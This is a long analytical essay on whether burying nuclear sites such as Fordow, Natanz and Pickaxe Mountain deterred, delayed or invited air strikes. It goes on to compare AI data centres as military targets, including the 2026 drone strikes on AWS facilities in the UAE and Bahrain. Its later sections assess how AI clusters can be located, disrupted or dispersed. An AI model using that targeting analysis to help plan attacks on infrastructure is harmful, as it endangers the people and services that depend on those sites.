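The IAEA's November report highlights the plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, which the agency calls the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. More than a year later, the agency does not know exactly where the plant is, what condition it is in or whether it contains nuclear material. It says it is "increasingly concerned" that Iran will not let inspectors visit the plant or see its design.

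Diplomats believe that the plant is in the tunnel complex at Isfahan, and the Institute for Science and International Security agrees. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". That statement, if true, is consistent with a location in the tunnels, which were among the targets, but it does not show that the bombs damaged any equipment. Iran may not have installed any centrifuges there before the war.

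The IAEA offered to look at the design in Tehran instead, which would not have required anyone to visit a bombed site. Iran's refusal is hard to explain by safety alone. Iran could be hiding a usable plant, or withholding plans that would help an attacker find the important rooms, as the stolen plans of Fordow may have done.

An undamaged plant at Isfahan would be especially worrying because the uranium may be next to it. Iran could then enrich the material without moving it in the open, where satellites could see it. But there is no public evidence that the plant has ever operated.

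### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran began digging at Pickaxe in 2020 to replace its wrecked centrifuge workshop at Natanz. Photographs later showed four entrances, each about 6 metres wide and 8 metres high. *Pickaxe Mountain*, an Associated Press report carried by UNB, says the James Martin Center, an American research centre, estimated a depth of 80 to 100 metres from the size of the waste heaps and other satellite data. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the halls at least 100 metres down, perhaps on several levels.

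Work at the site sped up after the June 2025 strikes. By the end of September, Iran had built a security wall around it, according to CSIS. In mid-February 2026, two weeks before the second war began, satellite photographs showed workers rushing to protect the site from air attack. Over the year, workers raised and reinforced the tunnel entrances, paved roads and cleared waste rock, according to CP24 (2026).

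It is less clear what Iran keeps there. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported an Israeli assessment that Iran might have moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain, according to DW. Ben-Yishai writes that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges going in since the autumn of 2025. The satellite photographs that CSIS studied are not enough to determine what is inside. Iran has not answered the IAEA's requests for information and access. Its president has called for inspectors to establish the site's purpose, but his government has never let them in.

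Iran has also been digging at Behjatabad since late 2025, according to *ইরানের রহস্যময় কর্মযজ্ঞ, যুক্তরাষ্ট্র এতো আতঙ্কিত কেন?*, a Bengali news report from The People's News 24. Iran has kept digging despite the bombing of Fordow, though it is not yet clear what these sites contain.

### Why nobody has bombed Pickaxe

Pickaxe was not bombed in either war, although nearby Natanz was. On 21 July 2026, Trump said that the Americans would hit the area "pretty soon, and very heavily". On the eve of the American elections in November, he said that the attack could be done within an hour. As of late November, he had not ordered it.

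Pickaxe's depth is the obvious explanation for its survival. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) describes the site as one of the last remnants of Iran's nuclear programme, and its analysts think it would be hard to destroy even with the heaviest non-nuclear American bombs. Trump has ruled out using a nuclear weapon. Fordow was nearly as deep, but its attackers had plans of the site and knew which shafts to aim at, whereas no plans of Pickaxe have become public.

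Pickaxe's depth does not explain why nobody bombed its entrances, which are visible from space. The Americans and Israelis bombed entrances at Isfahan and Natanz. Collapsing those at Pickaxe would not destroy the halls, but it would interrupt construction and trap any equipment inside. A task force of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that favours a hard line on Iran, would count leaving the site "inoperable and inaccessible" as success. But Iran could dig the entrances out again, and CSIS considers bombing the country every few months unsustainable.

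Perhaps Pickaxe Mountain has not been attacked because it has held nothing worth attacking. In June 2025 it was an unfinished construction site with no known centrifuges, while Fordow and Natanz were both enriching uranium. Trump's remarks became more conditional after July. In early September he said the United States could strike soon "if something is going on there", according to Financial News (2026). On 26 November he said the United States would "absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain" in any new attack, but added that "we haven't seen any real activity there" (Rai (2026), in *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume*).

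Those statements are better evidence than his boasts about how quickly he could destroy the site, because the reason he gives for waiting makes him look less bold. They are hard to reconcile with the Israeli claims, unless the US government doubts the intelligence or thinks that centrifuges in storage are not yet dangerous. Some experts opposed the decision to wait. In March 2026 Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States and Israel should deal with Pickaxe before ending major operations.

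Another possibility is that the Americans have only postponed a strike. Linn (2026) cites a CNN source who described a "planning sprint" to prepare decisive attacks on underground sites. Al-Monitor reported that the Pentagon had tested deeper-penetrating munitions, which could serve the same purpose. Such preparations give a president the option of attacking without committing him to it. Trump also had good reason to keep threatening Pickaxe during negotiations, whether or not he meant to bomb it.

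The most likely explanation is that Washington does not yet think there is enough inside to justify a difficult attack. The site's depth lowers the expected gain from a strike, and doubt about its contents lowers it further. If a strike on a full plant under the mountain would gain one expected year, a 30 percent chance that important equipment is inside cuts the expected gain to about four months. Better intelligence could make the strike attractive even with the same bombs.

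The record so far does not suggest that the digging at Pickaxe provoked either war. A government worried that the mountain would soon be out of reach would be expected to bomb it before the tunnels were finished, but the United States and Israel twice chose not to. If they attack after centrifuges start running there, the lack of a worthwhile target will look like the main reason they waited. If they attack as soon as a heavier bomb is ready, even though nothing new has been put inside, depth will look more important than it does now.

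## Across the cases, did hardening deter, delay or invite attack?

No single site can show whether burial protects a nuclear programme. At Pickaxe Mountain, the depth of the halls, doubt about what they contain and the state of negotiations each give the United States a reason to wait. Comparing many sites might help separate such reasons. Political scientists have compared many cases statistically, but mainly to explain which countries' programmes become targets, not whether burial protects a site.

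### Which programmes become targets

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another state's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that these cases were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. They argue that each of these conditions makes a rival's bomb look more threatening. Fuhrmann notes that every actual strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democratic one, although several democracies had also built the bomb or considered it.

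Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.9 to 4.8, where zero would mean no link, so the link is clearly positive but could be weak or very strong. This confirms the calculation, but they did not test whether other reasonable choices of cases or methods would give the same answer.

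Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that concern about international condemnation does not appear to matter either. In an earlier version (2009), they present this as a challenge to existing arguments about deterrence. In their view, states will accept severe consequences to stop a bomb they fear enough.

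None of the three predictors describes the facility itself, and neither the article's abstract nor the authors' later summary reports a result about burial. Data ending in 2000 would have been a poor test of burial anyway, because none of the attacks Fuhrmann describes from those years was on a plant inside a mountain. They include raids on a heavy-water plant in Norway, reactors in Iraq and Iran, and Iraqi enrichment buildings. Natanz became publicly known only in 2002, and Fordow in 2009.

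The summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012), does discuss dispersal. Like Fuhrmann's history, it contrasts Iran's scattered programme with the single facilities that Israel bombed in Iraq and Syria, and it adds that Iran might have undiscovered plants. It also notes that France refused to help Iraq after the Osirak raid, but that Iran depended less on foreign suppliers and had the people to rebuild. These points come from individual cases, not from the statistical model.

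They concluded in January 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Israel did not attack Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, after it had struck Iran directly in April and October 2024. That sequence fits the finding that violent conflict usually precedes attacks on nuclear facilities. It fits just as well with a simpler military explanation, that the earlier strikes weakened the plants' air defences. According to the Washington Institute, the April strike destroyed the radar of an air-defence battery that protected Natanz and Isfahan.

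Sobek, Foster and Robison's broader cross-national study of nuclear weapons programmes and the outbreak of military conflict supports the idea that a programme gives rivals a reason to settle disputes by force before the bomb is ready. This is good evidence that the commitment problem is real, but it does not show whether burying the programme deters, delays or invites attack.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

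Statistical models of this kind assume that any leader of a country would make the same choice. Whitlark (2021), in *All Options on the Table*, argues that the individual leader matters more than these models allow. In her account, only leaders who think the spread of nuclear weapons destabilises the world will consider a preventive strike, and they also judge whether they could deter the particular country once it had the bomb.

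An earlier article by Whitlark distinguishes considering force from using it. She counts leaders as considering force when they assign officials to the question and request studies of whether an attack is feasible. Volpe (2018), in *Article Review 91*, finds this distinction useful and examines how she applies it to American policy towards China in 1963 and 1964.

President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear plants or sending in covert paramilitary teams, and discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. On 21 June 1963 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that the idea of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities had come up at a White House meeting. The State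 Department's official history leaves out that passage, as the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) shows. Historians disagree about how seriously Kennedy took military action, but Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* describes a huge intelligence effort under him to find out what China was building.

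Some officials in Washington did not think a Chinese bomb justified a war. A State Department study of October 1963 accepted that the bomb would help China deter attacks on its own territory, according to the National Security Archive. But the study concluded that the bomb need not limit how the United States responded to Chinese aggression elsewhere in Asia, and that "present policies require no change". Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, received the study favourably, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Lyndon Johnson, who became president when Kennedy died that November, decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

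Whitlark attributes the change to the two presidents' beliefs. Kennedy had long feared the spread of nuclear weapons and doubted that he could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. Johnson had more faith in deterrence. China's programme was much the same under both men, so the comparison holds many other things constant.

Volpe finds gaps in Whitlark's theory. Kennedy had already ordered studies of how to stop the Chinese programme, so Johnson could consider force without ordering his own. He may have read them and decided that it was too late. After the Chinese test, Johnson's appointed committee of outside advisers explored using force against China's nuclear capability. The theory also does not easily explain why George H. W. Bush did not consider attacking North Korea, even though senior officials around him were firm pessimists about the spread of nuclear weapons.

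Her classification of George W. Bush also looks doubtful. She lists him as not having considered force against Syria, yet his advisers debated bombing al-Kibar and he was confident that the air force could destroy it. She may just be defining "considering force" narrowly.

Still, Whitlark's main point matters for any comparison of buried and exposed sites, because leaders facing the same target have often disagreed about whether to attack it. Begin believed that Peres would not have attacked Osirak. Olmert bombed al-Kibar after Bush refused to. Israeli ministers disagreed in 2011 about attacking Iran, although they all faced the same mountain site. A site's survival for a few years may therefore reflect who held office as much as how well its builders protected it.

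The Chinese plants that worried Washington were above ground. China and Pakistan both had exposed programmes, and both reached a nuclear test without suffering an air strike.

### Two of four in each row

The sites compared so far divide evenly.

| | Open attack | No open attack by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | Osirak, al-Kibar | Kahuta, Yongbyon |
| Protected | Natanz, Fordow | North Korea's tunnels, Pickaxe Mountain |

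Attackers hit two of the four exposed sites and two of the four protected ones, but eight sites are too few to show whether protection makes a difference. If chance alone decided which four sites were attacked, each of the 70 possible combinations would be equally likely. Of these, 36 split the attacks evenly between the two groups, and 32 put three attacks in one group and one in the other. Only the remaining two, with all four attacks in the same group, would be surprising, since they would come up about 3 percent of the time. A strong effect of burial could easily go unnoticed in a table this small.

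The result also depends on how we classify a few sites.

| Change to the tally | Exposed sites attacked | Protected sites attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Count Natanz as exposed because its cover was thin | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 |
| Leave out North Korea's tunnels because nobody has confirmed a production plant in them | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Add the conversion plant at Isfahan, which stood above ground | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
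| Add China's plants in 1963–64 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| The United States bombs Pickaxe Mountain | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Someone who wanted a particular answer could get it by changing one entry in the table. Natanz could reasonably be moved to the exposed row, because Raas and Long judged that Israel alone had a fair chance of destroying the plant, and this change makes protection look valuable. Leaving out the North Korean tunnels is also defensible, and it makes protection look dangerous.

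The eight cases are also not independent. Natanz, Fordow and Pickaxe Mountain belong to a single Iranian programme that Israel and the United States attacked in the same two wars. Counting by country leaves only five cases to compare, in which attackers struck Iraq, Syria and Iran and left Pakistan and North Korea alone.

Famous cases are also more likely to have ended in attack. Fuhrmann describes several little-remembered plans that were never carried out. Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, during the crisis of 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for help attacking the Y Plant, one of South Africa's key nuclear installations, from the United States, which did not agree. The Soviet Union also seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, when China already had the bomb. Governments seem to consider such attacks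 far more readily than they carry them out, so it is less surprising that a site escapes attack than the tally suggests.

### The wait between discovery and attack

The timing of attacks might show an effect that a simple count does not. If burial delays attacks, the buried plants should have gone unattacked for longer than the exposed ones after their enemies learned about them.

| Site | When rivals knew about it | First open attack | Time between |
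|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | 1975, when France agreed to supply it | September 1980 by Iran; June 1981 by Israel | 5 to 6 years |
| Al-Kibar | 2007, when Israel obtained photographs from inside | September 2007 | Months |
| Natanz | August 2002 | June 2025 | Nearly 23 years |
| Fordow | September 2009 | June 2025 | Nearly 16 years |

The two buried plants, Natanz and Fordow, lasted much longer. But Natanz, which had the thinner cover, survived longer after its discovery than Fordow, because the world learned about it earlier and both came under attack in the same month. If depth had determined when the plants were attacked, Israel would have had reason to bomb Natanz years before anyone bombed Fordow.

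Factors that had little to do with hardening also weighed against an attack on Iran in those years. President George W. Bush refused to let Israeli aircraft cross Iraq. Stuxnet and several explosions gave Israel and the United States a way to slow Iran's programme without a war. Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* finds that killing scientists, another covert method, is unlikely to end a programme and may strengthen a country's wish for the bomb. Israeli leaders could not agree on an attack between 2010 and 2012. The 2015 nuclear agreement limited the programme until Trump left it in 2018, and for years afterwards Hezbollah's missiles threatened Israeli cities.

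The conversion plant at Isfahan stood above ground, and Raas and Long put it on a public list of targets in 2006. Nobody bombed it until June 2025. If the burial of other sites had held Israel back, this plant should have been in danger much sooner.

A good objection is that once Iran had a large stock of uranium gas, bombing Isfahan would have achieved little while Natanz and Fordow survived. The rock over those two plants may therefore also have protected Isfahan, which had none. The objection is less convincing for the years before 2009, when Israel also left Isfahan alone even though the stock was smaller and losing the conversion plant would have hurt Iran more.

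In 2007 Israel bombed Syria's al-Kibar reactor but did not attack Iran, a contrast that first drew Whitlark to the subject, according to Georgia Tech. Israel had the same prime minister and air force in both cases, but Iran's Natanz plant had a thick roof and al-Kibar did not. Iran was also farther away, had several important sites, and lay beyond airspace that the Americans controlled. Israel wanted to destroy al-Kibar before the reactor started up, which was another difference. Because the roof is one of at least five differences, we can't tell from this comparison how much it mattered.

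Israel's strikes in October 2024 are better evidence that hardening delays attack. Israel hit a facility at Parchin that had hosted weapons-related research, as Dolzikova and Bronk describe. It did not attack the buried plants at Natanz and Fordow for another eight months, which is what we would expect if attackers hit easier targets first. But in October Israel also spared the conversion plant at Isfahan, which was within reach. It may have wanted to do some damage without starting the full war that an attack on the main plants would bring.

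At Fordow, by contrast, Israel had to wait for American help. Burial could account for years of that wait or only months, because Israel also needed time to weaken Iran's defences and overcome its own divisions.

### Does fear of retaliation explain more?

The pattern is clearer when the sites are grouped by their owners' ability to retaliate than when they are grouped by protection. India expected a raid on Kahuta to start a full war. American officials expected terrible losses in Korea and thought attacking China too dangerous. Neither India nor the United States attacked, although Kahuta, Yongbyon and the Chinese plants were all exposed. Iraq, which Israel attacked in 1981, was already fighting Iran and had no border with Israel. Syria, which Israel attacked in 2007, was much weaker than Israel. Iran could call on Hezbollah until 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's enrichment plants after destroying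 much of Hezbollah's arsenal.

This explanation fits every site in the tally except Pickaxe Mountain. The United States and Israel were already at war with Iran when they chose not to attack it, so Iran had already begun to retaliate. The mountain's depth and doubt about what it contains explain that case better.

The count of seven out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds, because knowing whether a country was attacked can bias our judgment of its power to retaliate. Syria could have fired missiles at Israel in 2007, and Israel kept quiet about its raid so that Assad would feel less pressure to respond. If Israel had called off the raid, Syria would now look like another state that had deterred an attack. Iran fired at an American base in June 2025, but the United States went to war with it again eight months later.

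The strongest argument against this explanation is Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding, from far more cases, that the prospect of retaliation was not a deterrent. The disagreement may come partly from what they counted. Their data include attacks that governments seriously considered but did not carry out, which is how Fuhrmann describes both Kahuta and Yongbyon. If fear of retaliation keeps leaders from ordering a strike but does not keep officials from planning one, an analysis that combines considered and actual attacks will understate its effect. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Fuhrmann and Kreps also draw conclusions about actual attacks.

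Another difficulty is that the states best able to retaliate are often the ones whose bombs a rival would fear most. North Korea's army made an attack on Yongbyon more dangerous, but it also made a North Korean bomb more frightening. These two effects could roughly cancel out in the statistics even if each is large, and they are hard to separate with so few attacks.

Fuhrmann's history also gives retaliation a larger role than the statistical result does, since he says that the expected military consequences helped stop the United States from bombing China and North Korea. It seems most likely that the threat of retaliation makes little difference in most cases but a large one in a few extreme cases, which would make the two findings compatible. Few countries could threaten anything like the destruction of Seoul, and the evidence that this threat mattered comes from Perry, who had the plan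 of attack and explained why he set it aside.

So the threat of retaliation probably explains more of the record than burial does. But it isn't reliable protection, because Israel and the United States have both attacked countries that could retaliate.

### Why threatened states dig

Any comparison between buried and exposed plants also has a selection problem. Governments that face a threat of attack are the most likely to bury their plants, so burial can look harmful even when it works.

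The invented figures below cover 200 nuclear plants, of which 100 belong to states that expect an attack and 100 to states that do not. In this example, most of the threatened states bury their plants and most of the others do not.

| Owner | Buried plants | Number attacked | Exposed plants | Number attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects an attack | 80 | 32 (40 percent) | 20 | 12 (60 percent) |
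| Does not expect one | 20 | 1 (5 percent) | 80 | 8 (10 percent) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33 percent) | 100 | 20 (20 percent) |

Burial cuts the risk of attack from 60 to 40 percent for owners who expect one and halves it for the rest. Yet the bottom row shows that, overall, attackers hit 33 percent of the buried plants and only 20 percent of the exposed ones. An analyst who saw only those totals would conclude that burial invites attack.

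In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang describes four strategies states use to pursue and protect a nuclear weapons programme. A hedging state assembles some of what it would need for a bomb but doesn't build one. A sprinting state builds as fast as it can. A state in sheltered pursuit builds a bomb while a great power tolerates the programme for its own reasons, and a hiding state builds one in secret. According to Narang, fear of preventive attack drives many of these choices and leads some states to hide and others to seek a protector.

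Pakistan in the 1980s is an example of sheltered pursuit, since the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. China sprinted for the bomb in the 1960s. NDU Press (2024), in a review of the book, notes that only major powers can sprint and that all of them already have the bomb. States with a powerful protector or a large army can build in the open, which makes exposed plants look safer in any tally. North Korea may have judged that it could do the same when it put new centrifuges in a surface building at Yongbyon.

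By Narang's count, ten states tried to develop a bomb in secret, and only South Africa succeeded. Discovery can bring sanctions or, as in Syria, an attack. Experts at a workshop described in Carnegie Endowment's *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021) called hiding the most disruptive proliferation strategy. The low success rate suggests that a state should not rely on secrecy alone, but it is not a fair measure of how well hiding prevents air strikes, because a hidden programme can also fail through foreign pressure or lack of skill.

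The selection problem can also hide successful deterrence. If a plant is so deep that no air force bothers to study an attack on it, it will never appear in a list of attacks that governments made or seriously considered. Researchers who work from that list will miss the strongest cases for burial. Pickaxe Mountain and Fordow are in the comparison only because Israel and the United States considered bombing them.

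Signorino and Tarar (2006) criticise statistical tests of deterrence on similar grounds. Each side acts on what it expects the other to do, but researchers often use standard methods, such as logit models, that ignore this. A state may bury its plant because it expects a raid, and its rival may drop the raid because it expects the plant to survive. Researchers who treat the burial as unrelated to the threat of a raid will misinterpret both decisions.

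### A verdict on each effect

The best-supported conclusion is that hardening made the same damage much harder to do. Confidence in this is high because comparing the surface plant at Natanz with the buried plant at Fordow, in the same country and the same war, is enough to show it. The evidence that burial saved much equipment is weaker, since the attacks apparently ruined most of the centrifuges anyway. The tunnels at Isfahan probably helped save Iran's uranium, but confidence in that is moderate because Iran could have hidden the same containers somewhere shallow.

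Hardening probably also delayed an attack on Fordow, by leaving Israel dependent on American bombers. We can be moderately confident that there was a delay, but not about how many years it lasted. The evidence that hardening delayed an attack on Natanz is weak, because the exposed plant at Isfahan went unbombed for almost as long.

There is little evidence that hardening has deterred an attack altogether. No public record shows a government that was ready to strike and gave up because rock protected the target. Pickaxe Mountain may become the first clear case, but the United States might still bomb it, and Trump's stated reason for waiting is that he has seen no real activity there. Confidence that hardening deters attack should be low, though the most successful deterrence would leave little trace.

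There is also little evidence that hardening a nuclear plant has ever invited an open attack. Fordow did make Barak and Netanyahu want to strike sooner, but no attack came before the plant opened. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 also don't fit a pattern of striking before hardening is finished, since the attackers hit finished plants and twice left the unfinished mountain site alone.

Putting the plants at Kahuta and Yongbyon underground would probably not have changed whether anyone attacked them. India believed it could destroy Kahuta and the United States believed it could destroy Yongbyon, but both held back mainly because they feared a war. Confidence in this judgment is moderate for Yongbyon, where the officials who planned the strike have explained their reasons, and somewhat lower for Kahuta, where the Indian cabinet's papers remain secret.

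## How do AI clusters differ from nuclear plants as targets?

Iran could run Fordow inside a mountain partly because centrifuges use little power and give off little heat. The largest AI clusters use thousands of times as much power as a small centrifuge plant, which makes them much harder to bury or hide. But unlike enriched uranium, a trained model can be copied, so a cluster's owners can store a copy in another country before an attack.

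### A thousand megawatts of heat

In November 2026 the largest AI site was New Carlisle, an Amazon data center that serves the AI company Anthropic. Its chips could draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research organisation Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in September, could draw about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

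These figures are estimates of capacity, and a site may draw less on any given day. They leave out power for cooling, which would typically add about 20 percent at an Amazon site. Epoch AI says about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat. The table compares New Carlisle with Osirak and with a centrifuge plant that could make roughly one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The last column shows the water flow needed to carry away each site's heat if the water warmed by 10 degrees Celsius.

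| Facility | Power or heat | Water flow |
|---|---|---|
| Small centrifuge plant | 0.2 MW | 5 litres a second |
| Osirak at full power | 70 MW | 1,700 litres a second |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 25,000 litres a second |

At the same rate per machine, even the 50,000 centrifuges Iran planned for the underground halls at Natanz would use about 10 megawatts, or 1 percent of New Carlisle's capacity.

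Companies have put data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Burying a thousand-megawatt cluster would be harder, because it would still depend on outside power lines and large outside cooling equipment to remove its heat. Natanz had a similar weakness in its power supply, and Fordow in its air shafts.

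It is also difficult to hide a cluster in an ordinary building, whereas a centrifuge plant can pass for an industrial shed. Clancy and Naugle (2026) point out in *AI Sovereignty* that the newest AI hardware needs liquid cooling and far more electricity than older data centres may be able to supply.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI finds AI clusters through company announcements, building permits, satellite pictures and sometimes thermal images. If it doesn't know how many chips a site has, it may estimate the site's power from the visible cooling equipment. Secrecy about the chips therefore doesn't hide a large cluster's rough size.

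The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) describes a Huawei site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the Horinger site's power at 170 megawatts, revised down from 184. If a private research group can measure a Chinese cluster this well from abroad, intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

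Smaller data centres are harder to find. Epoch AI warns that it may miss those below 100 megawatts, and that together they can use a significant amount of power. A government could try to hide a large amount of computing capacity by dividing it among many small buildings, but it would then have to train its models across them.

A cluster's activity is also much harder to observe than its size. According to Epoch AI, companies may use the same data centre to experiment with models, train them and run them for customers, and can divide it among several users. A satellite photograph doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering questions from the public. A cluster resembles Pickaxe Mountain in this respect. A government that wanted to stop one particular training run would need information from inside the company, much as Israel needed photographs from inside al-Kibar.

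### Training one model in several places

A uranium programme can spread enrichment across several sites with little loss of speed. Iran enriched uranium at Natanz and Fordow at the same time, and the work did not require communication between the two plants. Each cascade operates independently, and a truck can carry the product of one plant to another.

Chips that train a single model depend heavily on one another. Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. At each step the chips process different batches of data, calculate how the weights should change, and pool their results before going on. *Guerre en Iran*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, explains that the links between chips become a bottleneck when the machines are far apart. A company that splits its cluster often gets less useful computing for the same budget, and its training run takes longer.

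Suppose training for a model with a trillion weights is split between sites that must exchange two bytes per weight after every step. Sending those 2 terabytes over a link that carries one terabit a second takes 16 seconds. If each step needs 10 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the transfer, training runs at about 38 percent of its normal speed. Exchanging results only once every 500 steps almost eliminates the delay, but the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model worse.

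Companies have already trained large models across more than one site. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in several data centres joined by its own fast network. The same year, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets groups of machines train separately for hundreds of steps between exchanges of data. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data. But the largest model in those experiments had only 400 million weights, so they do not show that the method would work as well for a frontier model.

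As training runs grow, more companies may have to split them across sites. Epoch AI projected that within two years the largest run could use the computing power of 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It projected the equivalent of 1.4 million for Colossus 2, which it then expected to be the most powerful site of 2026. But companies are also building much larger single sites. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would have more than twice New Carlisle's current power by 2028.

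Splitting a training run across sites protects it only if the other sites can continue when one is lost. Suppose a company trains a model at five equal sites and loses one. If the other four have a recent copy of the weights and can divide up the work again, the rest of the run takes 25 percent longer. If the run needs all five sites, losing any one stops it, so an attacker has five places to interrupt the work instead of one.

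A country can have a dispersed AI industry even if each company trains its models in one place. The three largest American sites, each with more than 800 megawatts, have different owners, and destroying one would leave the others running. By contrast, Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had only one reactor to lose. American companies can also rent computing capacity from one another. Epoch AI (2026) cites an arrangement for Anthropic, which already uses New Carlisle, to use Colossus 2 from June 2026.

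### The drone strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a drone hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In its public log, AWS (2026) at first reported only connection trouble and a local power problem. Almost five hours after its first entry, it added that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire, and that the fire service had cut the power. Late the next day it confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by landing nearby. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from firefighting caused more damage.

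AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that AWS designed its guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, not missiles. The data centers were exposed facilities, and drones were enough to damage them, whereas damaging Fordow required the heaviest conventional bombs.

AWS divides each region into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over. After the first strike, applications that customers had spread across the zones kept running. Then a second zone in the UAE failed. AWS had built its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone, but not two, and customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region.

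| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two of three zones badly impaired | One zone damaged |
| April | Region unable to support customers reliably | Second zone disrupted; region unavailable |
| 30 April | AWS expects repairs to take several months | AWS expects repairs to take several months |
| 15 September | AWS cannot restore data held only in one zone | AWS cannot restore data held only in the region |

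AP described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike software failures that had interrupted AWS services around the world. But the journalist Kutuzov relays a Guardian report that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi could not pay for taxis, order food or check their bank balances on their phones.

AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and has promised a further update on Bahrain in early 2027. It has described no new defences against drones in its public log.

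The Emirati government is considering much more. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. In September 2026 Reuters, citing people familiar with the project, reported that the UAE would probably spread most of it across the country. Officials were also considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, and backup power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was going ahead as planned, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

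Kutuzov also cites Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, who said that owners can't hide data centres but can give them air defences. Data centres with air defences would be like Kahuta, defended but still exposed.

### Why these were not preventive strikes

Amazon did not say who was responsible for the attacks (Fox Business, *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*), but Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed them. The Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). BolNews' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* ties this motive to the Bahrain facility in particular. Iran's Fars news agency said the operation was meant to expose the role of such centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work.

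These statements may be propaganda. Kutuzov doubts that the United States or Israel would run combat AI on commercial servers in Arab countries. He also cites Sean Gorman, an American military contractor, who thought that any effect on military operations would probably be luck and that Iran mainly wanted to pressure its opponents by disrupting their economies. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026), a partisan Iranian account, presents the attacks as retaliation against Gulf states that host foreign forces.

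All these explanations concern a war already under way. A preventive strike on AI development would aim to stop a rival from building a more capable model later, and none of the Iranian statements mentions that aim. AWS sells general computing to governments, universities and businesses, and no public report indicates that a leading model was trained at the three sites. Destroying them would have done little to slow American AI companies, whose largest clusters were in the United States. The closest nuclear parallel is Iraq's wartime bombing of Bushehr.

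Clancy and Naugle cite the Iranian drone strikes as an example of how one state can degrade another's AI capability. They list chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as things a rival may try to reduce. The UAE did lose computing capacity in the strikes, but that doesn't establish why Iran attacked.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) discusses a different kind of attack, one meant to stop a rival from getting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task. Governments have a reason to go to war over AGI if they believe it would let its owner dominate everyone else. The danger is greatest if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI that way. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and it played no visible part in the attacks on Amazon.

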